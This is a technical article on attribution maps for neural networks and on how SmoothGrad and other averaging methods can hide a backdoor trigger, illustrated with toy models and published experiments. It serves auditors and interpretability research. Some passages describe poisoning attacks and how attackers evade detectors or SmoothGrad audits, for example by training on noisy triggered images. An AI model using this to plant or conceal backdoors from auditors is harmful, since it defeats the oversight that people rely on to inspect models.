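# When smoothing an attribution map hides a backdoor

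## Attribution maps, backdoors and what an auditor wants to see

An attribution map explains a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much the output depended on each part of the input. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and software displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. For a language model, the parts are words or fragments of words. People who build and inspect neural networks use these maps to check whether a model reached its answer for an acceptable reason. For example, they can check whether a network that labels a photograph "harvester" responded to the machine or to the field around it.

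The simplest maps are noisy, so practitioners usually average them, which generally makes them easier to read. They may average over noisy copies of the input, neighbouring pixels, several reference inputs or a whole dataset. Averaging can cause problems when the behaviour worth finding is narrow and rare. The standard example is a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature.

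### How the basic methods assign their scores

We can treat the model as a function f that turns an input x with d parts into one number, such as the score for the class "harvester". An attribution map is then a list of d numbers, one for each part. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this list as a division of credit or blame among the parts. Attribution methods differ in how they divide it.

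The oldest attribution method in common use relies on the derivative. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a model that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. In that model, the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the output with respect to each pixel. One backward pass computes them all. A pixel scores high if a tiny change to it would change the output a lot. These scores form the raw gradient map, which involves no averaging.

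A derivative describes only the immediate surroundings of the input, which can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a network with a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU (the rectified linear unit, a common building block) passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although moving the input from 0 to 2 made all the difference to the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, takes a reference input x′ (for images, often a black picture), moves in a straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the derivative on the way:

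IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the derivative is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey take the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5. With (1, 0) as the reference, it gives the first feature 0 and the second 1. Both maps are correct for the same model and prediction, and they differ because they compare the input with different references.

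Occlusion uses no derivatives. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the classifier's output at each position. Covering a Pomeranian's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball in the picture was still visible.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced an attribution method that works near the end of the network instead of at the pixels. There, a convolutional network has turned the image into a stack of small grids, called feature maps, each showing where some pattern occurred. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a grid and averages these derivatives into one weight for that grid. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map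 is as coarse as the layer it came from, which in the networks the paper describes is 14 by 14 cells, or roughly one cell for every block of 16 by 16 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide.

Two further methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which cuts the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and records the output each time. It then fits a linear model to those records, giving more weight to samples closer to the original, and uses the fitted coefficients as the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes features becoming known one at a time, with each credited for the change in expected output when it is added. A feature's final score is its average credit over every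 possible order. Lundberg and Lee also proved that LIME's regression returns these same values for a particular choice of weights.

The raw gradient is the only one of these methods that does no pooling. Integrated gradients averages along a path, Grad-CAM averages over positions, and SHAP averages over orderings, while occlusion and LIME treat a whole patch as one unit. Even if an auditor has never deliberately smoothed a map, they may well be reading an average already.

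### Why raw gradient maps look grainy

In a raw gradient map of an ordinary photograph, bright pixels are scattered across the object and background, and they only roughly match the object's outline. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked one pixel's derivative as they moved an image in small steps towards a copy with very faint random noise. The first and last images looked identical to a human, and the classifier labelled every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivative fluctuated substantially, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

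Some of this follows from how the networks work. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its derivative is constant within each piece and jumps at the borders. The jumps become more erratic as the network gets deeper. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) plotted the derivative of toy networks with one input and one output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The derivative changed gradually in a network with one hidden layer, but looked like white noise in one with 24. In their analysis, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, leaving about a thousandth after ten. Skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer, slow this decay considerably. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

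Training affects how grainy a gradient map is. *SAM* (2020) reports that the gradient maps of robust classifiers, which withstand small adversarial changes to their input, are smooth without any averaging and hardly change when a lot of noise is added to the image. So the grain can't come from taking derivatives alone, since the same operation on a different model gives a clean map.

On one reading, the grain in a gradient map is error, and a good method should remove it. Smilkov and colleagues conjecture that the fluctuations are essentially meaningless. A local average of the gradient would then be more informative than its value at one point, so their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the input. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) offers experimental support. Kim and colleagues replaced the upper left corner of every training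 image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures, with random pixels and trained a network on the result. The corner could not help with the task, and accuracy barely changed, yet the gradient maps had nonzero scores there. They conclude that such maps can be untruthful, but add that the grain may not all come from irrelevant features.

On the other reading, the grain accurately reflects a model with many sharp transitions. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how rounded the kink in their ReLUs was. The gradient maps contained more fine detail when the kink was sharper. They trace the grain to the function the network has learned and argue that a smoothing method explains a substitute for the model rather than the model itself.

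The random-corner experiment is weaker evidence for the first reading than it looks. A nonzero derivative in the corner means that the output shifts slightly when those pixels change, even though they are useless for telling a cat from a lorry. The experiment shows that a gradient map is a poor guide to what *ought* to matter for the task. That is hardly a defect for somebody searching for hidden behaviour, because a backdoor is a response to something that ought not to matter. The second reading also has a gap, because a transition can be real and still have had no part in the decision under examination. *SmoothGrad* left the choice between the two readings open in 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain.

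### Backdoors

The feature that sets off a backdoor is called its trigger. Inputs that contain the trigger are called triggered, and all others are called clean. Many authors call a backdoor a "trojan".

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) describe the threat to a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer keeps back a set of test images and accepts the network only if it scores well on them. A dishonest trainer can poison the training data by adding images with the trigger and a false label, and still hand over a network that passes the test. Gu and colleagues built a classifier of American road signs that classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. Backdoors such as one set off by a yellow Post-it note reduced accuracy on clean images by less than one per cent.

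An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning very few training images. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) stamped a small picture, such as a smiley emoji or a strawberry, onto one training image in 3,000. The stamp covered about 8 per cent of the image, and after training it produced the false label 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the backdoor. Backdoors triggered by an everyday object already in the scene, such as a fork meant to turn any picture into "cicada", worked only 31 to 43 per cent of the time.

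Researchers who study attribution maps plant backdoors on purpose so that they know the right explanation in advance. *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020) gives the example of a network that labels any image with an added yellow square "tench", a freshwater fish. For a clean photograph of a harvester, the attribution map highlights the harvester. When the square is added to the bottom right corner, the network labels the photograph "tench" and the map highlights some hay, so anyone who trusted the map would look for the problem in the hay instead of the square.

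The trigger's known location shows only approximately which pixels the network uses. A network may respond to one edge or corner of the trigger and ignore the rest, and a map that marks only that part is then correct. Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of their stamps to keep the network from learning the sharp outline instead of the picture.

### What the auditor has in hand

How much an attribution map can help depends on which inputs the auditor has. A **triggered-input audit** follows an incident. The auditor has the harvester photograph with the yellow square and wants to know why the model answered "tench". The cause is somewhere in the image, and a good map should highlight it.

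In a **mixed-data audit**, the auditor has a large collection of inputs, such as the poisoned training set, and does not know which few contain triggers. At the rate Casper and colleagues used for their stamps, one map in 3,000 would come from a triggered input. Nobody inspects 3,000 maps closely, so the auditor will be strongly tempted to summarise them.

The customer in *BadNets* faces a **clean-input audit**, in which none of the available images contain the trigger and the model behaves correctly on all of them. Casper and colleagues point out that a method that relies on a dataset cannot discover a backdoor unless the dataset already contains the trigger. Even a perfectly faithful attribution map of a clean harvester photograph cannot mark the yellow square, because the square is not in the photograph.

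Averaging plays the same role in the first two audits. It keeps what the samples have in common and suppresses what varies between them, which includes both grain and rare, sharp behaviour. Suppose the grain is independent between samples, and a strong response to the trigger appears in a fraction p of them. Averaging n maps divides the typical size of the grain by √n and multiplies the response by p. With 50 maps, the grain falls to about a seventh. A response present in all 50 keeps its full strength, so it stands out about seven times more clearly than in a single map. A response present in only one falls to a fiftieth, so it is about seven times harder to tell from the grain than in the map that contained it. Averaging makes the response stand out more only when p is above 1/√n, here about seven maps in 50.

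Whether smoothing hides a backdoor depends on how often the response to the trigger recurs among the averaged samples. In a mixed-data audit, the samples are different inputs, so the poisoning rate largely determines how often the response recurs. In a triggered-input audit, the samples may be noisy copies of one image that contains the trigger, so the frequency depends on whether the backdoor still fires after noise is added.

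## How SmoothGrad averages over noise and what happens to a sharp response

SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of a single input. A person can still see the trigger in every noisy copy of a triggered photograph, but in some copies the noise may disturb it enough to switch the backdoor off. How much of the trigger remains in the average depends on the noise level and the shape of the model's response. For simple shapes, this amount can be calculated exactly.

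### The algorithm and its original settings

The procedure that Smilkov and colleagues introduced has four steps:

1. Choose the class score f to explain, a number of copies n and a noise level σ.
2. For each copy, draw a separate random number for every input value from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and add these numbers to the input x.
3. Compute the raw gradient map ∇f at each noisy copy.
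4. Average the n maps, value by value.

As a formula, with εₖ for the noise added to copy k:

SG(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a fraction of the range of input values and recommend 10 to 20 per cent. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, a noise level of 15 per cent shifts a typical pixel by about 38 steps, which is plainly visible. They saw little further change in the maps beyond about 50 copies. They chose these settings because the maps looked clear and still followed the structure of the image, so the settings are weak evidence of how well a map would show a trigger.

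Noise of this size also pushes some pixels out of the valid range. If values run from 0 to 1, a pure white pixel ends up above 1 in half the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) treats the effect of such copies as a second source of noise, added by SmoothGrad itself, and puts its share at up to 12.6 per cent. This especially affects artificial triggers. A bright yellow square has red and green at the maximum and blue at zero, so noise pushes about half of its values outside the valid range.

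### The average is the gradient of a blurred model

Suppose we replace the model with its average output over the noise, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)], where E stands for the average over all possible draws. This is a Gaussian blur, but it acts on the model's output as the input values change, and it does not mix neighbouring pixels. Moving x a little moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the change in the average output equals the average of the changes:

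∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of copies grows. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states that SmoothGrad on a model equals the raw gradient map of the blurred model. This identity holds for ReLU networks because their output is continuous. It would fail for a model whose output jumped, because the derivatives on either side of a jump do not reflect it.

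Averaging over more noisy copies therefore brings the map closer to the gradient of the smoothed function f_σ, but no closer to the gradient of the original function f. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) describes the average as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of f_σ and a biased estimate of the gradient of f.

We can also estimate SmoothGrad scores without derivatives. *GLIME* (2023) shows that if we use least squares to fit a linear function to the model's outputs on the noisy copies, the coefficients converge to the SmoothGrad scores. As σ shrinks to zero, these coefficients become the raw gradient. A SmoothGrad score is thus the slope of the best straight-line fit over a neighbourhood, and σ sets the size of that neighbourhood.

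The blur makes the map more stable. Wang and colleagues prove that if the model's output never exceeds F in size, moving the input by a distance r changes the SmoothGrad map by at most 2Fr/σ², where σ is the noise level. Doubling the noise level cuts this limit to a quarter. The limit is the same no matter how sharply the model responds, because the blur flattens sharp responses.

### Which changes the blur removes

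The flattening can be calculated exactly for a sine wave. Suppose the output varies with one input value as sin(ωx), where a larger ω means faster oscillation. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the whole wave, and therefore its slope, by exp(−σ²ω²/2). At σ = 0.15, a wave that completes one cycle over the full range of the input value keeps 64 per cent of its slope. A wave that completes a cycle in half the range keeps 17 per cent, and one that does so in 0.3 of the range keeps 0.7 per cent.

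Taking the derivative has the opposite effect, because it multiplies a wave's height by its frequency ω and so amplifies fast oscillations. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes SmoothGrad as a combination of the two effects. The derivative weights high frequencies more heavily and noise suppresses them, so the map mostly reflects a middle band of frequencies. For the signed average, the combined factor is ω × exp(−σ²ω²/2), which peaks at ω = 1/σ. Frequency here means how fast the output changes as a single pixel gets brighter or darker, not how fine the detail is across the picture. Changing σ moves the band, and the paper's examples from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, differ visibly between noise levels.

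A sharp step in the output contains waves of every length. The blur removes the short waves and leaves the long ones, so the step becomes a wide, gentle slope instead of vanishing.

All of this applies to signed averages, in which positive and negative slopes can cancel. Many heat maps show only the size of each score. Dropping the sign after averaging is harmless, but if it is dropped before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of the blurred model. For the wave sin(ωx), the signed average falls towards zero as σ grows, while the average absolute slope approaches 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the steepest slope. An average of absolute values therefore keeps fast fluctuations, whether they come from grain or from a trigger.

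Mehrpanah and colleagues recommend averaging the squares of the slopes, because symmetric noise makes the signed average miss any response that is symmetric around the input. If the output peaks exactly at the input and falls off equally on both sides, the slopes cancel and the score is zero. The argument is sound, but their formula for the squared average includes a factor that damps high frequencies, which cannot be right in general. As we add more noise, the average squared slope of a fast wave settles at half the square of its steepest slope. Squaring therefore protects the grain from cancellation just as much as it protects a sharp response.

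### Does SmoothGrad smooth anything?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the blurring identity. They expanded the noisy gradient as a Taylor series around the input and averaged it term by term. The odd powers of the noise average to zero. With one input value, the result is:

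SG(x) ≈ f′(x) + (σ²/2) f‴(x) + (σ⁴/8) f⁗′(x) + …

where the last term shown contains the fifth derivative. The first term is the raw gradient, untouched, and none of the others looks like a smoothed gradient. Seo and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, and that it adds information about higher derivatives instead.

The whole series, rather than any single term, is equivalent to the blur. For the wave sin(ωx), every two further derivatives multiply the slope by −ω², so the series adds up to the raw slope times 1 − σ²ω²/2 + σ⁴ω⁴/8 − …, which is the expansion of exp(−σ²ω²/2).

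The series has a more serious weakness when the response is sharp. It uses only derivatives at the input and assumes that the function is smooth there. Inside any linear piece of a ReLU network, all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series reduces to the raw gradient, while the noisy copies land on other pieces with other slopes. The expansion therefore fails when the noise reaches far beyond the nearest kink. Seo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that most networks are only piecewise smooth and reply that networks can approximate smooth functions well, but this does not make the expansion valid at that noise scale. *SmoothHess* (2023), which measures how features interact, handles the problem by working with the blurred network, which has derivatives of every order even though the original does not.

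### Adding noise to the weights

In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) vary SmoothGrad by perturbing the network's weights instead of the input. They multiply every weight by a random number close to 1, compute a map, and average the maps from about ten networks perturbed this way. They recommend enough noise to remove about 5 per cent of the network's accuracy above chance. FusionGrad combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad and uses half the usual noise level for each.

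Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs, so that the evidence had to lie in or near the digit. Their localisation score, which measures how many of the highest-ranked pixels fall on the digit, rose from 0.73 for the raw gradient to 0.83 for SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad and 0.84 for FusionGrad. A faithfulness score based on removing pixels rose only from 0.34 to between 0.35 and 0.37. The networks had no backdoors, and a map scores well on localisation by highlighting the object, which is wrong when the label depends on a sticker in the corner.

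More relevant to backdoors, Bykov and colleagues observed that SmoothGrad's recommended noise level of 10 to 20 per cent was strong enough to push inputs across the decision boundary, and classification accuracy fell significantly. They suggest that SmoothGrad works partly because some noisy copies land near the boundary, where the output changes most steeply. If they are right, the average smooths out fluctuations in the gradient near the input, but also includes gradients from points where the model gives a different answer.

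### A toy trigger on a steep ramp

A toy model shows how these effects play out for a trigger. Its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and do not come from a trained network. Input values run from 0 to 1, and two of them affect the output. The first is an ordinary feature with a constant slope of 30, so its attribution is 30 in the raw map and after any amount of smoothing. The second is the trigger. The output rises by H = 10 as the trigger crosses a ramp of width δ = 0.01, and is flat on either side of the ramp.

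Suppose the input sits exactly halfway up the ramp. The raw gradient for the trigger is H/δ = 1000, more than thirty times the score of the ordinary feature, and nobody could miss it. Now add noise. A noisy copy has a slope of 1000 if it lands on the ramp and zero if it lands anywhere else, so the smoothed score is 1000 times the probability of landing on the ramp:

(H/δ) × [2Φ(δ/2σ) − 1]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian random number is less than z. At σ = 0.15 the probability is 2.7 per cent and the score is about 27. The trigger has dropped from far above the ordinary feature to just below it.

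When the ramp is much narrower than the noise, the formula is close to H/(σ√2π), which does not depend on δ. Making the ramp ten times steeper would multiply the raw score by ten but leave the smoothed score almost unchanged. The smoothed score still depends on how far the output rises and on the noise level. The trigger scores about 40 at σ = 0.10 and about 20 at σ = 0.20, so two auditors who both follow the original recommendation could rank the two features in opposite orders.

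These scores assume an unlimited number of copies. With 50 copies at σ = 0.15, no copy lands on the ramp in about 26 per cent of runs, and the trigger then scores exactly zero. Each copy that does land on it adds 1000/50 = 20 to the average, so the possible scores are 0, 20, 40 and so on. In about six runs out of ten, the trigger scores 0 or 20, which is below the ordinary feature's 30. The individual maps would reveal the trigger, because it scores either 0 or 1000 in each of them, while the ordinary feature always scores 30.

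The straight-line fit described in *GLIME* would do better in this example, because almost every copy lands on one side of the ramp or the other and its output shows which. For the ramp alone, a fit to 50 outputs gives 27 with a typical error of about 3, while the average of 50 gradients has a typical error of about 23. This advantage does not carry over easily to photographs, because a colour image 224 pixels square has about 150,000 values and an ordinary least-squares fit needs at least as many copies as coefficients.

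The Taylor series formula of Seo and colleagues fails at the midpoint of the ramp. Every higher derivative is zero there, so the formula gives a smoothed score of 1000, while the correct value is 27.

### A toy trigger that is fully switched on

When the trigger of a reliable backdoor is clearly present, the output has usually reached its upper level and stopped changing. Such a response is saturated, and its raw gradient is zero, as in the one-input network of Sundararajan and colleagues.

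Suppose the trigger consists of k input values, and the output rises by H = 10 only if every one of them is above its own threshold. Let each value exceed its threshold by a margin m = 0.15, and let the ramps at the thresholds be much narrower than the noise. The raw map gives every trigger value a score of zero. With enough copies, SmoothGrad gives each one a score of about:

(H/σ) × φ(m/σ) × Φ(m/σ)^(k−1)

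where φ is the bell curve of the standard Gaussian distribution. The first two factors describe how often the noise carries this value down to its threshold, where the slope is steep. The last factor is the probability that the other k − 1 values all stay above theirs. If any of them drops below, the backdoor is off and this value makes no difference.

The table gives the score for each trigger value and, in brackets, the percentage of noisy copies in which the backdoor still fires. A trigger of 27 values is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours.

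| Values in the trigger | Raw gradient | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 (99.9%) | 13 (93%) | 16 (84%) | 15 (77%) |
| 9 | 0 | 0.9 (99%) | 7.4 (54%) | 4.1 (21%) | 1.9 (10%) |
| 27 | 0 | 0.9 (96%) | 2.1 (15%) | 0.2 (1%) | 0.02 (0.1%) |

When the trigger is a single value, smoothing reveals it even where the raw map missed it completely, and the best noise level equals the margin. The best noise level falls as the number of conditions grows. A trigger of 27 values scores highest at about σ = 0.075, where each value scores 4. At the recommended σ = 0.15, almost none of the score is left, because the noise switches off the backdoor in 99 out of 100 copies.

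The scores summed over the whole trigger are 16, 36 and 5 at σ = 0.15, so a patch of nine values might be noticeable as a region even though no pixel in it stands out. If the ramps are 0.01 wide, a one-value trigger scores zero by chance in about 44 per cent of runs with 50 copies.

A smoothed map can look empty even when the backdoor is firing. In the first column of noise levels, σ = 0.05, the backdoor fires in nearly every copy, but every trigger value scores less than 1. Noise this weak rarely carries a value down to its threshold, so nearly all the copies sit on the flat part of the response, as the original input does. The raw map didn't show the trigger either, so the noise has neither hidden nor revealed it. In this model, the smoothed score is highest when the noise switches the backdoor off in some copies but not others.

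### How well real triggers survive noise

Experiments are needed to determine whether a real backdoor resembles the table's upper rows or its lower ones. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) defines a trigger's robustness for an image as the proportion of noisy copies to which the network still gives the attacker's label. Each copy is the image with the trigger in it plus random Gaussian noise. This proportion corresponds to the percentages in the table.

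The most direct evidence at SmoothGrad's noise levels comes from face recognition. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested triggers that people wore, including sunglasses, a bandana and small facial tattoos. Gaussian noise was then added to the test photographs, with a standard deviation of 1 to 60 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. The upper end is about 24 per cent of the range, more than Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The backdoors triggered by the sunglasses and the bandana, the two largest objects, kept working at high rates even where the network's ordinary accuracy had visibly dropped. For some smaller triggers, the attack's success rate fell along with ordinary accuracy.

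Backdoors in agents that control simulated robots and vehicles also tolerate some noise, though the tests used less of it. *BAFFLE* (2022) reports that disturbing the triggers changed the backdoored agents' average performance by only 0.6 per cent across four tasks. In one of these, driving from camera images, the noise altered pixel values by at most an eighth in either direction. *TrojanTO* (2025) randomly scaled each trigger value up or down by at most 5 per cent. The success rate stayed at 100 per cent in one simulated-robot task, but fell from 89.5 to 88.5 per cent in a second and from 98 to 90 per cent in a third, which the paper describes as a gradual decline. Disturbances of 5 per cent are too small to show what would happen at 15 per cent.

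Subtler triggers are much less robust to noise. The WaNet attack uses a slight warp of the whole image as its trigger, which is the same for every picture and hard for a person to see. Xiang and colleagues trained 20 networks with this backdoor on each of two datasets, German road signs and house numbers, and classified each test image by majority vote over 1,024 noisy copies. The attack's success rate fell quickly even at small noise levels, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed. If SmoothGrad were applied to a warped image, the model would therefore no longer respond to the trigger in most of the noisy copies, and the averaged map would mainly explain the model's ordinary behaviour.

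A backdoor that survives noise may not survive other kinds of image corruption. In *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) applied 15 standard corruptions to images, each at five levels of severity. A backdoored network lost accuracy on clean images at a similar rate under most of the corruptions, but on triggered images the backdoor withstood some corruptions very well and failed under others.

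Liu and colleagues used the contrast to build a detector called TeCo. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity at which the predicted label changes, and it flags the image if those severities vary widely. Its average AUROC across seven attacks and five datasets was 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The result shows that triggered images respond unevenly to corruption, but the score combines all 15 corruptions, so it doesn't isolate the response to Gaussian noise.

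Taken literally, the second toy model does not fit the face-recognition results well. Sunglasses cover thousands of pixels, and if each one had to pass its own threshold, 15 per cent noise would switch the backdoor off almost every time. A network can instead add the pixels up and compare the total with a single threshold, so that the noise partly cancels. With the same margin of 0.15 per value and the same noise level, the backdoor would then survive in 84 per cent of copies for one value and in 99.9 per cent for nine. If this is how the network works, large triggers survive noise best, which matches the results for the sunglasses and the bandana.

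A trigger that survives the noise still shows in the smoothed map, but more faintly the flatter the response has become. In the version that adds up nine values, each value scores only about 0.1 after smoothing, because the noise hardly ever brings the total down to the threshold. Real networks are less extreme, since the score for the attacker's label usually keeps some slope even when the trigger is fully present. If that slope recurs in every noisy copy, averaging preserves it while reducing the grain, so SmoothGrad makes the trigger easier to see.

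Most of these experiments also used heavily poisoned training data, which probably makes triggers look more robust. The face-recognition networks were trained on data that was 25 per cent poisoned, and Liu and colleagues poisoned 10 per cent, while Casper and colleagues put the trigger in only one image in 3,000. Xiang and colleagues note that strong robustness usually comes from placing the trigger in a wide variety of training images. A backdoor learned from a few examples may respond to a narrower range of inputs, in which case noise would switch it off more easily.

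An attacker can also shape how a trigger responds to corruption. Liu and colleagues trained backdoors with an extra penalty designed to make triggered and clean images react alike when corrupted. For SSBA, an attack with an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, the penalty reduced TeCo's AUROC on one dataset from 0.87 to 0.59, while the attack still succeeded 92 per cent of the time. Evading TeCo with a simple BadNets patch reduced the attack's success rate much more, from 95 per cent to between 30 and 74 per cent, depending on the strength of the penalty. An attacker who expected a SmoothGrad audit might try a more direct method and train on noisy triggered images with their correct labels, so that the backdoor works only on images without added noise.

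Noise can even expose a backdoor when no triggered image is available. Xiang and colleagues' detector adds noise to copies of one clean image from each class and records the label that the network assigns to each copy. If a trigger is robust and changes the image only slightly, some noisy copies fall within the region where the backdoor fires, and the attacker's label turns up too often across the classes. At its most sensitive setting, the detector flagged 75 to 95 per cent of networks with a small patch as the trigger, depending on the dataset. It raised no false alarms on two of the three datasets and flagged 25 per cent of the clean networks on the third. The detector identifies backdoored networks and the suspected label, but it does not show where the trigger is or what it looks like.

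An auditor who has a triggered image can measure the effect of the noise directly. Computing a gradient map already involves running the network on each noisy copy, so recording the predicted labels takes almost no extra computation. If 48 of 50 noisy copies of the harvester photograph with the yellow square are still classified as "tench", the noise has not switched the backdoor off. If only three are, the averaged map mostly reflects behaviour other than the backdoor, and the auditor should repeat the analysis with less noise. Sarpong and Commey argue that any attribution result should come with the assumptions behind it, including the distribution of the perturbations. For SmoothGrad that means reporting σ, and it would also be useful to report how many copies kept the backdoor's label. A high count alongside a blank map suggests a saturated response, which the auditor should not mistake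 for the absence of a trigger.

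## Whether more stable explanations are less faithful

The usual argument for averaging attribution maps is that it makes them more stable. If two photographs look identical and the model gives both the same label for the same reason, their maps should agree. When the maps differ, a reader cannot tell which one to believe. Raw gradient maps often differ for such photographs, and methods that rely on random sampling can produce two different maps for a single photograph. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) shows two runs of LIME that mark different parts of the same image. Someone who controls the input can also change a map on purpose, without changing the label, by making alterations too small to see.

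This argument assumes that the model treats both photographs the same way, which may not hold near the point where a backdoor activates. Two copies of a triggered photograph can look alike and still get different labels, one because of the harvester and the other because of the yellow square. Faithful maps of the two would differ, so if the maps are the same, at least one is wrong.

### Filtering out unusual scores

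Gan and colleagues developed a filter called MeTFA that works on top of any attribution method. It makes noisy copies of the input, ten by default, and computes a map for each. SmoothGrad takes the mean of the ten scores for each pixel, whereas MeTFA estimates their median. To test whether a pixel matters, MeTFA counts how many of its ten scores exceed a threshold. If the true median were no higher than the threshold, each score would have at most an even chance of exceeding it, and the chance of all ten doing so would be less than one in a thousand. The same counting method gives a confidence interval for the median, and the smoothed map averages only the scores inside that interval. With ten copies and a 95 per cent interval, the formula drops the lowest score and the two highest.

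The filter makes maps more stable. When Gan and colleagues applied it to RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image, the typical variation of a pixel's score between noisy inputs fell from 0.116 to about 0.05. They report only a slight effect on standard faithfulness scores and a clear gain on "robust" versions, which average those scores over noisy copies of the image.

For a backdoor, the scores that MeTFA drops may be the important ones. Gan and colleagues want protection from abnormal extreme values, but a sharp response can look just like one. In the toy ramp of the previous section, the trigger scored 1000 in fewer than 3 per cent of noisy copies and zero in the others. Its mean score is 27 but its median is zero, so the trigger disappears from a map of medians. MeTFA also assumes that the noise barely changes the model's output, which is false when the noise switches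 a backdoor off.

### A guarantee about a smoothed classifier

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) define stability differently in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*. They keep the features that an explanation marks as important and hide the rest. The explanation is stable if revealing any of the hidden features leaves the predicted class unchanged. In one of their examples, a classifier labels a photograph "goldfish" with 99 per cent confidence, and with 96 per cent confidence when given only the quarter of the image that SHAP ranks highest. Revealing one more patch of 28 by 28 pixels changes the label to "axolotl".

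Their remedy replaces the classifier with its average prediction over many masked copies of the input, each of which keeps each feature with probability λ. Revealing one feature affects only the copies that keep it, so it can change the average probability of a class by at most λ. If the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by a margin g, no other class can overtake it when at most g/(2λ) features are revealed. With a margin of 0.8 and λ = 1/8, the guarantee covers three features. Since g cannot exceed 1, λ must be at most 1/2 for the guarantee to cover even one feature.

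The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original. Suppose a backdoor needs all four features of its trigger, and each mask keeps each feature independently with probability λ = 1/4. On average, only one masked copy in 256 contains the whole trigger. The averaged classifier then has almost no backdoor left, and its explanation could be provably stable without marking the trigger.

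### Measuring faithfulness and stability separately

To find out whether stability costs faithfulness, we need a measure of each. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed two that later work often uses. Infidelity treats the map as a prediction. Take a change I, subtract it from the input x, multiply the change in each input value by that value's score, and add up the products. The total is the fall in output that the map Φ predicts, and infidelity is the average squared difference between this and the actual fall:

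INFD(Φ, x) = E[(I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here E averages over whatever distribution of changes the user has chosen. Max-sensitivity measures instability as the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most a distance r:

SENS(Φ, x) = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Lower is better for both measures. Yeh and colleagues point out that the most stable explanation is a constant. A heat map that highlights the centre of every picture, whatever the model, has a max-sensitivity of zero, so stability cannot be the only goal.

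No such trivial map scores best on infidelity, but the best map depends on the changes that the user chooses. In the toy ramp, the raw score is 1000 and the smoothed score is 27. If the trigger value falls by 0.005 from the middle of the ramp, the output falls by 5. The raw map predicts exactly 5 and the smoothed map about 0.13. If the value falls by 0.5, the output still falls by only 5, because the response is flat below the ramp, but the raw map predicts 500 and the smoothed map about 13. The raw map is therefore more faithful for tiny changes but far less faithful for large ones.

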